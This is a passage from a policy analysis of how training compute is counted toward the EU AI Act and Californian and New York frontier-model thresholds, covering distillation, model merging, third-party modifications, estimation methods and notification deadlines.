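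In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers at Apple measured how a student model's performance depends on the compute used to train it and its teacher. Distillation beat ordinary training, up to a point, when a teacher already existed or served many students. When a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training made better use of the total compute. Training a huge teacher just to keep one model under a legal threshold would therefore waste compute, but most large developers already have a teacher and can use it repeatedly.

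The other result concerns reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 73% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, the model scored 47%. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the European threshold. The Alibaba model had already been pre-trained, and the gain was largest in mathematics, so this does not show that a small model can match a large one at everything. But no fixed multiplier could describe both this saving and the saving in general language ability.

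Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the threshold by ten for any model built with techniques such as distillation, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP and the American one to 10^25. But if the true saving for a model were only 2.5 times, the equivalent European threshold would be 4 × 10^24, so a threshold of 10^24 would cover many models weaker than those the law was written for. They also propose covering a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which requires no estimate of the saving.

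### When the teacher belongs to a competitor

A student model's developer may know little about its teacher, as in the distillation that three American security agencies alleged in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

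The agencies call distillation the critical core of these companies' development strategy, but some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, among its teachers. Even if the agencies are right about the general pattern, they do not establish how much of any particular model's ability came from a teacher.

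Running the teachers would have taken very little compute. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The dispute over compute is therefore almost entirely about the training of the teachers. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, one of the twelve teachers the agencies list for DeepSeek, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Counting that in full would put V3 at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, without including the other eleven teachers.

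DeepSeek could not calculate the real figure because the American companies have not published their compute. The AI Office is better placed to do so, because a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission its estimate of the compute, to two significant figures. Officials should therefore hold totals for many of the teacher models sold in Europe, but they would still need to know which teachers a student model had learned from. The agencies say the Chinese companies sent their requests through resellers that hid who they were, and a developer that declared a rival's closed model as its teacher might be admitting that it had broken the rival's terms of use.

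The agencies point out the same gap in cost figures, calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. In August, senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, which targets foreign adversaries that extract capabilities from American models. The bill concerns access to the teacher, so it would not necessarily change how anyone counts the student's compute.

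### Should the teacher's training count?

The main argument for counting the teacher's compute is that a threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous capabilities, and a student can inherit those capabilities without the compute that produced them. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole, and think accounting standards that leave it open may have little effect. In 2025, CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, listed distillation among the reasons FLOP thresholds may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

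Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. The EU AI Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when a company uses them only internally. However, an official would first have to find out that the teacher exists. In California, training such a teacher makes a company a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. The student would still need no transparency report if it was not a frontier model itself.

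Most arguments against counting the teacher's compute are about the effect on people outside frontier labs. If the teacher's training counted in full, a hobbyist who trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a few thousand answers from a frontier chatbot would have a model with a total above 10^26 FLOP. Counting only part of the teacher's compute would not solve this, because nobody knows how to work out what share to attribute to a few thousand answers. Teacher models can also have teachers, and web text now includes a great deal of chatbot writing, so it is unclear how far back the count should go.

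Critics object that counting a teacher's training toward each of its students counts the same compute many times. This objection is as weak here as it is for synthetic data reused in several models. Double counting is a real problem, though, when the teacher and student share earlier training. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek distilled R1 into V3 without including R1's compute in V3's quoted cost. But DeepSeek built the R1 it released on V3's base model, so adding that R1's full training compute to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice in a single total.

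The case against adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total is stronger than the case for it. A developer cannot report a number it has no way to find out, and the full sum would reflect the teacher more than the student. The Commission's decision to count the compute used to run the teacher is reasonable, because that amount grows with how much the student uses the teacher, but it does little to close the loophole. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, compute equal to about 0.015% of the threshold was enough to transfer most of the skill.

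New York's repealed provision would have dealt with the loophole more directly, by covering a student model because its teacher was a frontier model, without adding the teacher's compute to the total. The $5 million minimum would have excluded hobbyists, and the one-step limit would have avoided tracing a model back through every earlier distillation. A developer distilling a competitor's model would still have had to know whether that model exceeded 10^26 operations, but that is much easier to find out than an exact total, especially if the competitor has to publish safety information about models above the threshold.

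## Is computing added up across separate runs, merged models and different companies?

European and American rules both add up all the compute that one developer uses to train the same parameters, however many runs it takes. The European Commission has also written rules for when a developer combines several models and when one company continues training a model that another built. California and New York have not, and it is unclear whether a company that continues training another's model must add the first company's total to its own under their laws.

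### One base model, several releases

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and, over a year, sells three assistants made from it, each with its own round of reinforcement learning. The developer can train each new release from the previous one or from the base model.

| Release | New compute (FLOP) | Total if it continues from the previous release | Total if it starts again from the base |
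|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Summer | 1 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Autumn | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 (over) | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Each release's total includes the whole 8 × 10^24 FLOP of the base, and the developer cannot divide that figure among the three products. By contrast, Denain and Wu counted a shared base only once when they estimated what AI companies paid for training.

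Multiplying every figure by ten gives the American case. The clause that California and New York share adds "subsequent" reinforcement learning to the original run, so an autumn release that continues from the summer one reaches 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. The two earlier releases stay below the threshold because the clause treats each as a separate, "preceding" model. If the developer instead starts each release from the base model, the autumn release totals only 9.5 × 10^25. An attorney general could argue that the spring and summer work on the same base also counts, because the clause covers "any" later training of a preceding model. But the threshold covers only computing that a model was "trained using", and that work did not shape the autumn release's parameters.

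The European answer is less certain, because the European Commission treats all of a provider's work after the large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. The three assistants are therefore versions of one model, even if each starts from the base, and a cautious provider might add all three rounds and report 1.1 × 10^25. But the Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and no more than 9.5 × 10^24 contributed to any version on sale. Counting each version separately seems better, because otherwise a company could cross the threshold by selling twenty narrow variants of a modest base without building anything powerful.

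A provider would gain little by arguing that a long second round of pre-training creates a new model whose compute is counted from zero. Even if the Commission agreed that the model was new, its guidelines would still require the provider to include the compute used to train the parameters it started from.

Some developers update a model so often that it has no distinct releases to count. Cursor, for example, kept applying reinforcement learning to Composer 1.5 after launch and compared versions on live users. The computing used for small updates still adds up. An American developer that has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and adds 2 × 10^23 every week, would pass the threshold of 10^26 in the sixth week.

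The Commission's broad definition can also help a provider. Companies that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. Kourabi and Patel say GPT-5 shares a base with GPT-4o, which reached the market in 2024. If they are right, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off, is legally a later version of GPT-4o and also has until 2027 to comply.

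### Merged models and reused parameters

A developer can merge two models with the same architecture into one by averaging the parameters in matching positions. The European Commission's rule on existing parameters applies here too, so the provider must include the compute used to train every model it merged.

The guidelines don't explain how to count compute that merged models share. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, turns one copy into a mathematics specialist and another into a coding specialist with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and merges the two. Each specialist has a total of 7.5 × 10^24, and adding those totals gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But that sum counts the base's pre-training twice, and the compute actually used is 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only this unique compute, and the Commission's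 wording does not require a provider to count the same operations twice.

The difference is larger when a developer averages snapshots of a single run, a common practice at the frontier. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer averages the snapshots taken at 80%, 90% and 100% of the run. Adding up the compute used to reach each snapshot gives 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 5 × 10^24 to train.

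Erben and colleagues also warn that merging usually improves a model by less than the added compute would suggest, so a rule that adds up the training compute of the merged models may discourage a useful technique. They would still count that compute, because merging produces new parameters. The Commission treats merging differently from distillation, so it would have counted the training of DeepSeek's V4 specialists if DeepSeek had averaged their parameters instead of distilling them into a student model.

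A developer can also attach new parts to a finished model, for example to let a text model read images. The existing model's total still counts, and so does the new training, even if the developer freezes the old parameters. A frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token instead of 6, because the computer doesn't calculate a correction for it. Adding 5 billion trainable parameters to a frozen model with 50 billion and training on a trillion tokens would add about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

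#### Ten models of 10^25 each

Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model by turning existing models into its expert blocks. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, should count as 10^26 when combined this way. They would count only the largest part, which gives 10^25. The Commission's rule gives 10^26, because the developer has integrated the parameters of all ten. These figures equal the European and American thresholds respectively, which apply only to models above them. The developer would probably need to train the blocks jointly to make them work together, and any such training would push the total over the threshold.

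Erben and colleagues argue that combining the models mostly makes use of abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could use the rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. For instance, one model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and nine trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each add up to about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer would report only 9.9 × 10^24 and stay under the European threshold. They found no evidence that anyone does this, and would reconsider the rule if it happened.

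The Commission's rule is better. Erben and colleagues add the unique compute of two specialist models if the developer averages them, and add the total compute of separate image and text models if the developer fuses them. There is no obvious reason to count only one model when the same models are arranged as experts. Adding everything may overstate what the combined model can do, but a European provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence of the model's capabilities.

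A developer does not have to add up the compute of its models if it keeps them separate and uses a program to send each question to the one likely to answer it best. Erben and colleagues would not add the compute of such an ensemble because no parameters change, and the Commission's rule covers only combined parameters. Two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay under the European threshold as an ensemble, but would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, if the developer merged them.

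California and New York have no rule on merging. Their clause refers to "the original training run", in the singular, but a merged model has two. A developer that merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^25 operations each could call one run the original and argue that only the averaging, which takes almost no compute, is a modification. The total would then be 6 × 10^25, even though the merged model's parameters came equally from both runs. The better total is 1.2 × 10^26, because the model was "trained using" both, and Californian statutes generally treat the singular as including the plural.

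### Abandoned runs and experiments

Developers discard a lot of the training they do. The European Commission's exception for research that only adds to staff knowledge can cover this training, and Erben and colleagues would leave any discarded branch of development out of the total.

The same principle applies within a single run. Suppose a developer plans a run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, notices a fault 60% of the way through, and finishes the run from a copy saved at 40%. Its chips have performed 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the 1.4 × 10^24 between the saved copy and the fault did not contribute to the final model and should not count. A developer that calculates its total from chip-hours has to subtract that part.

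Whether an abandoned run counts depends on what the developer does with the resulting parameters. If the developer stops a disappointing run after 4 × 10^24 FLOP and deletes the model, none of that compute counts. If it uses the parameters to start the next run, all of it counts. If it uses the failed model to generate private training data, the compute used to generate the data counts, but the compute used to train the failed model does not.

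These exclusions cover much of what AI companies do with their chips. In their March 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of released models' final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
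|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs by dividing each model's estimated FLOP by the realistic speed of the chips, then multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. The shares are uncertain. For example, the video model Hailuo 02, whose compute they had to guess, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training estimate, and removing the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12%.

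The Commission would still count some of the other 77 to 90%, including much of the synthetic data generation. The figures are also shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP. Even so, excluding experiments probably removes more compute than any other exception in the guidelines, apart from the one for teacher models.

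Excluding experiments is still right, because they help many later models and there is no obvious way to divide their compute among those models. Counting them would also penalise the company that discovers a method, which would report several times as much compute as an imitator with an identical model. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the testing, although their evidence, from three companies, is weak.

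The American acts do not mention abandoned runs. A model is not "trained using" a run whose parameters its developer deleted, so the natural reading, like the European one, is that the run's computing does not count toward the model's total.

### A second company continues the training

Post-training Cursor's Composer 1.5 reportedly took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor never disclosed where the base model came from, according to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a commentary on the company's announcements. If Cursor pre-trained the base model itself, it adds the compute from both stages. If another company did, it is unclear whose compute counts.

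The origin of Cursor's next model, Composer 2, is clearer. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that its Kimi K2.5 model provides the foundation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* puts Cursor's share of that model's total compute at 85%, or about 5.7 times the compute used for the base.

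#### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes a provider.

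The Commission uses a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given set of examples takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 6 × 10^26 the European threshold would be 2 × 10^26, nearly seven times the Californian one.

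A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback threshold. If the original poses systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider when its own training uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fallback is usually much stricter than the normal rule. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, about thirty times the 3.3 × 10^22 allowed under the fallback. A modifier therefore has good reason to make an estimate or ask. Cursor had a commercial partnership with Moonshot, so it could hardly claim it had no way to find out.

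Cursor's ratio of three to one is about nine times the one-third limit. The ratio in FLOP would be lower if Robinson was comparing chip time. It would also be lower if the original model had no systemic risk, because the Commission then uses its narrower total, which probably excludes most of the compute used to generate rollouts. Neither adjustment alone is likely to bring Cursor below one third. A company that did less training could fall on either side of the limit, depending on whether it counted its rollouts.

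A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data. If the original model already poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models.

The guidelines do not directly address a modification that pushes an ordinary model over 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier used three times as much again, the same proportion as Cursor, which adds 9 × 10^24. The modifier's own compute is under the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The rule on starting from existing parameters should apply, so the modifier would have to count the base model's compute and notify the Commission.

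The one-third rule leaves a gap for models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If nothing else counted, another company could add up to a third of that, 3.2 × 10^24, and bring the total to 1.29 × 10^25 without becoming the modified model's provider. DeepSeek would not be responsible either, because a model's lifecycle includes only work by its provider or on its behalf. The same could happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could respond by treating the one-third figure as only indicative and finding that the change was significant anyway.

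In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third test and called the test primarily forward-looking. Cursor released Composer 2 eight months later. The commentary on Composer 2 notes that Cognition also built its SWE-1.5 coding model by post-training another company's open model, which outsiders believe came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

#### The open question in California and New York

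SB 53 and New York's act define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used", so it is unclear whether one company's computing counts toward another's total.

The ambiguity matters most for small modifications. If a company did 85% of the training itself, as Cursor reportedly did for Composer 2.5, its own compute passes 10^26 once the total reaches about 1.18 × 10^26, so the question matters only for totals between those two figures. If the company did 75%, the upper figure is about 1.33 × 10^26. If it did only 5%, the upper figure is 2 × 10^27, so the answer would decide its status for almost any frontier model it fine-tuned.

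This is a reason to think that the second company does not inherit the total. If it did, a student who fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer in an afternoon. SB 1047 had a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations to prevent this, and the EU has its one-third rule. SB 53 has no minimum for modifiers, which makes sense if the legislature expected the words "has used" to exclude them. Under that reading, however, a company could double the compute in a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and still not be a frontier developer.

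Joint projects raise a similar problem. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In Europe, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider and would count all the compute. In California, two partners that each supplied 8 × 10^25 operations might each claim to be below the threshold, although their model took 1.6 × 10^26. A court would probably reject that argument if they had trained the model together, because each would have "used" the whole cluster for its own product.

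### Could a developer split the work to stay under?

Suppose a developer plans 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training and wants to stay under the European threshold, or plans ten times as much and wants to stay under the American one.

| How it splits the work (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs in sequence on the same parameters, 8 + 4 | Over: cumulative total | Over: "subsequent" training counts |
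| Two separate models, 6 + 6, then merged | Over: combined parameters count | Probably over |
| Two separate models, 6 + 6, used side by side | Under | Probably under |
| An unrelated company adds 4 to a model of 8 | Over, and the second company is the provider | Model over, but the second company probably has no duties |
| An unrelated company adds 2.5 to a model of 9.5 | Over, but perhaps nobody has to notify | Model over, but the second company probably has no duties |

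Splitting one model's training into stages doesn't keep its compute below the legal threshold in any jurisdiction. Using two separately trained models side by side can, but neither model benefits from the other's training, so the developer loses much of the advantage of the extra compute. Distillation is more attractive because the student model can benefit from a teacher model whose training compute isn't counted in the total.

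The rules are weakest when training is split between companies. In Europe, work a contractor does on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. But several independent companies could pass a model along, each adding slightly less than a third of the original model's training compute. Starting from 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one company could add 1.9 × 10^24 and the next 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25. The last company's addition is below a third if the "original model" is the one it received, but above a third if it is the one at the start of the chain, and the guidelines do not specify which.

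In California, a corporate group could have one subsidiary pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another add 4 × 10^25. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together to decide which frontier developers are large, but it has no such provision for compute. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the two subsidiaries acted as one developer, or that the first subsidiary's operations counted toward the second's total when the second took over the model.

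## How is the total estimated, and when must a developer know it?

Developers can't measure a model's training compute exactly, so they estimate it from either the chips they used or the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission accepts both methods, allows an error of 30%, and expects the first estimate before pre-training starts. California and New York don't prescribe a method, error margin or date for the estimate, but their laws apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

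### Two methods

The hardware method starts from the chips. The European Commission gives this formula:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. One of the Commission's own examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With the Commission's usual H100 figures, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives:

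(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23, a negligible error. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a language model, that comes down to the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes:

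6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer trained this model on 10,000 H100s for 42 days at 25% utilisation, the hardware method also gives 9.0 × 10^24. But a developer that assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its example, would have reported 1.8 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%, which for this run gives a total from 7.2 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25.

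Developers usually find U by measuring how many tokens the chips process per second, converting that to operations per second, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. The conversion uses the same count of operations per token as the architecture method, so the totals from the two methods will agree even if that count is wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the architecture method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. The hardware method suits the Commission's rule less well than it would suit a rule that counted everything the chips did, because the Commission leaves out several activities that use the same chips.

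### Why the two estimates diverge

Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits. The H100 speed used above is for 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit speed is typically double that. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer using the hardware method has to enter the peak speed for the format it used. If the developer in the example had trained in 8-bit numbers at 25% of the 8-bit peak, the total would have been 1.8 × 10^25, and entering the 16-bit speed by mistake would have halved it. When a chip processes both formats at once, Erben and colleagues would use the faster speed for everything, which would tend to overestimate the total.

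Mixture-of-experts models are easier to miscount with the architecture method than with the hardware method. The Commission offers its shortcut only for "some dense" models, in which every parameter is active, and tells providers to enter the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Erben and colleagues would enter only the active parameters. The hardware method needs no such adjustment, because the chips skip the inactive blocks.

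The shortcut also omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a long text to one another. Erben and colleagues checked this for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a fuller formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, which reinforcement learning on long tasks could require.

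Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method much less certain, because chips sit idle for more of the time. Suppose the developer in the example keeps its 10,000 chips for another 14 days of reinforcement learning:

| Utilisation during reinforcement learning | Compute added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 (under) |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 (over) |
| 25%, carried over from pre-training | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 (over) |

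Denain and Wu assume a range of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, and within that range the total could be above or below the threshold. The architecture method avoids this problem, but the developer needs separate token counts for rollouts, scoring and updates to use it.

When several programs share a chip, monitoring tools can measure how busy the chip is but not how much of the work belongs to each program. A developer that trains its reward model on the same chips as its main model therefore cannot use the chip records to subtract the reward model's training, which the Commission excludes from the total. The developer could train the two models on separate chips, but moving data between them might slow the work down. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques.

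The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass. This uses the chips without improving the model. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 operations to the usual 6, so a total based only on how busy the chips were could be a third too high.

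Despite these problems, the methods usually give similar answers. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 estimates for models whose developers had published enough detail. The average gap was a factor of 1.4, with a spread of 0.68 either way. In the annex to their study, they recommend that developers use both methods and take the harmonic mean of the results, which leans towards the smaller number. If the methods gave 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The geometric mean, which they use to justify their 20% exemption, would be just over it, so a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to specify which average to use. Combining the estimates is still a good idea, because a developer free to choose one method can choose the one with the lower total.

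### The 30% margin

The European Commission did not adopt the combined estimate. It lets a provider use any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

A provider whose best estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. It does not have to notify the Commission, even though its model might be over the threshold, because the threshold applies to the best estimate. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 does have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure might be 7.7 × 10^24.

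The margin is meant for imprecise figures and should not excuse a provider that leaves out an activity it knows it has to count, such as generating private synthetic data. But an official who sees only the total cannot tell an omission from an honest error. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports, in which the official could see what was missing. They also propose that regulators publish approved estimation methods and acceptable error margins.

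The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no equivalent rules. A developer does not have to report its compute total to anyone, and the transparency report it publishes with a new model covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The act protects statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not a developer that wrongly concluded it was below 10^26 and published nothing. The attorney general would have to show in court that the true total exceeded 10^26, and could seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

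New York's new state office for frontier AI could require large developers to report a compute total, and explain how they calculated it, without a new statute. The Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the March 2026 amendments, requires these developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. That list doesn't include compute, but the statement must also include whatever else the office requires, and the office can add reporting duties by regulation.

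### When a developer has to know

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, because they allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is over 10^25, the two-week period begins. If it is under, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's development. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

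Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage:

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before pre-training | Rough model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Small test runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and better estimates |
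| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and a reliable estimate |
| Starting pre-training | Day 0 | First measurements |
| Finishing pre-training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The actual compute used |

They recommend notification when the developer commits the chips. Elsewhere they put that point at one to three weeks or three to four weeks before pre-training, so the timing is only approximate. The Commission may still learn of a model only after training has started. For example, a provider that commits its chips on 1 March and starts pre-training on 8 March has until 15 March to notify.

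When the notification period should start also depends on how far above the threshold the developer plans to go. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP can be sure months ahead that it will pass 10^25, even if its estimate is wrong by a factor of three. On the wording of Article 52, its two weeks to notify should start then. Waiting until the chips are committed makes sense only for a model close to the threshold.

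#### When the plan changes

These timetables assume that pre-training takes most of the compute and that the developer plans it in advance. Reinforcement learning can make both assumptions wrong. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^24, and correctly decides that it need not notify. Months later, it begins reinforcement learning at 10^23 FLOP a day, intending to stop after ten days. On day 8 the model is still improving quickly, so the developer decides to continue until day 30.

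The total will now be 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks start on day 8, when the developer changes its plan, and end on day 22. The model reaches the threshold on day 20. The developer could therefore notify the Commission about a week before training ends and still meet the two-week limit, though perhaps not the requirement to notify "without delay".

The start of the two weeks is harder to determine if the developer sets no end date and keeps training while the model improves. The Commission's test is whether passing the threshold is reasonably foreseeable and "reasonably likely". For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that providers notify when they commit to a training programme that they project will pass the threshold within a set period. They also want providers to submit their minimum and maximum planned durations. The maximum is the better basis for deciding whether to notify,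 since otherwise an open-ended run could reach the threshold before anyone had formally predicted it.

Scaling up post-training also leaves a developer less time to give notice. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer building on an existing model can skip the design stage and may need fewer test runs, so it can move from decision to finished model much faster.

In California and New York, the test is whether a developer intends to pass the threshold, whereas in Europe a reasonable likelihood of passing it is enough. A developer that thinks it might pass 10^26, but has not decided to, does not yet "intend" to use that much computing. If the same change of plan happened at ten times the scale, a Californian developer would become a frontier developer on day 8 without having to tell anyone. New York's disclosure statement covers the developer and lasts two years, so a company that had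 already filed could continue training, while one that had not would have to file during the run.

### Who can check the total

In Europe, the AI Office can demand a provider's documents and compare its hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute. It can also estimate the chip-hours from the energy used in training, which providers must document. Erben and colleagues would treat an implausible gap between the figures, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of a breach. This test is loose because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and a provider that falsified all its figures consistently would pass.

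Cloud companies' billing records are independent evidence of how much compute a developer used, and they also show how the chips were connected. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time they were used gives an upper limit on the customer's compute. But the AI Office has no clear legal power to demand these records, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The records may also be incomplete or missing, because a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or own the data centre itself.

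Reinforcement learning weakens this check further. Pre-training stands out in the records because it needs thousands of closely connected chips for months. A developer can generate rollouts on smaller, scattered groups of chips, and that work would look much like serving customers.

Officials could also use scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model would normally need to perform as well as it does. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spotting models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Better algorithms or distillation could equally explain such a result, so it would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that the provider understated its total.

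To find undeclared training runs, officials could keep a register of large computing clusters or require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but that technology was not available when Erben and colleagues published their study in 2025.

All these checks are too coarse to tell 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. An employee who knows what the company left out could show which is right, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The California Legislature aimed its new protections at staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training clusters are more likely to know the total, but they would usually have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Assembly's text of the New York amendments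 has no whistleblower section, although AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among the law's features.

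## Which reasoning models fall under a threshold on each way of counting?

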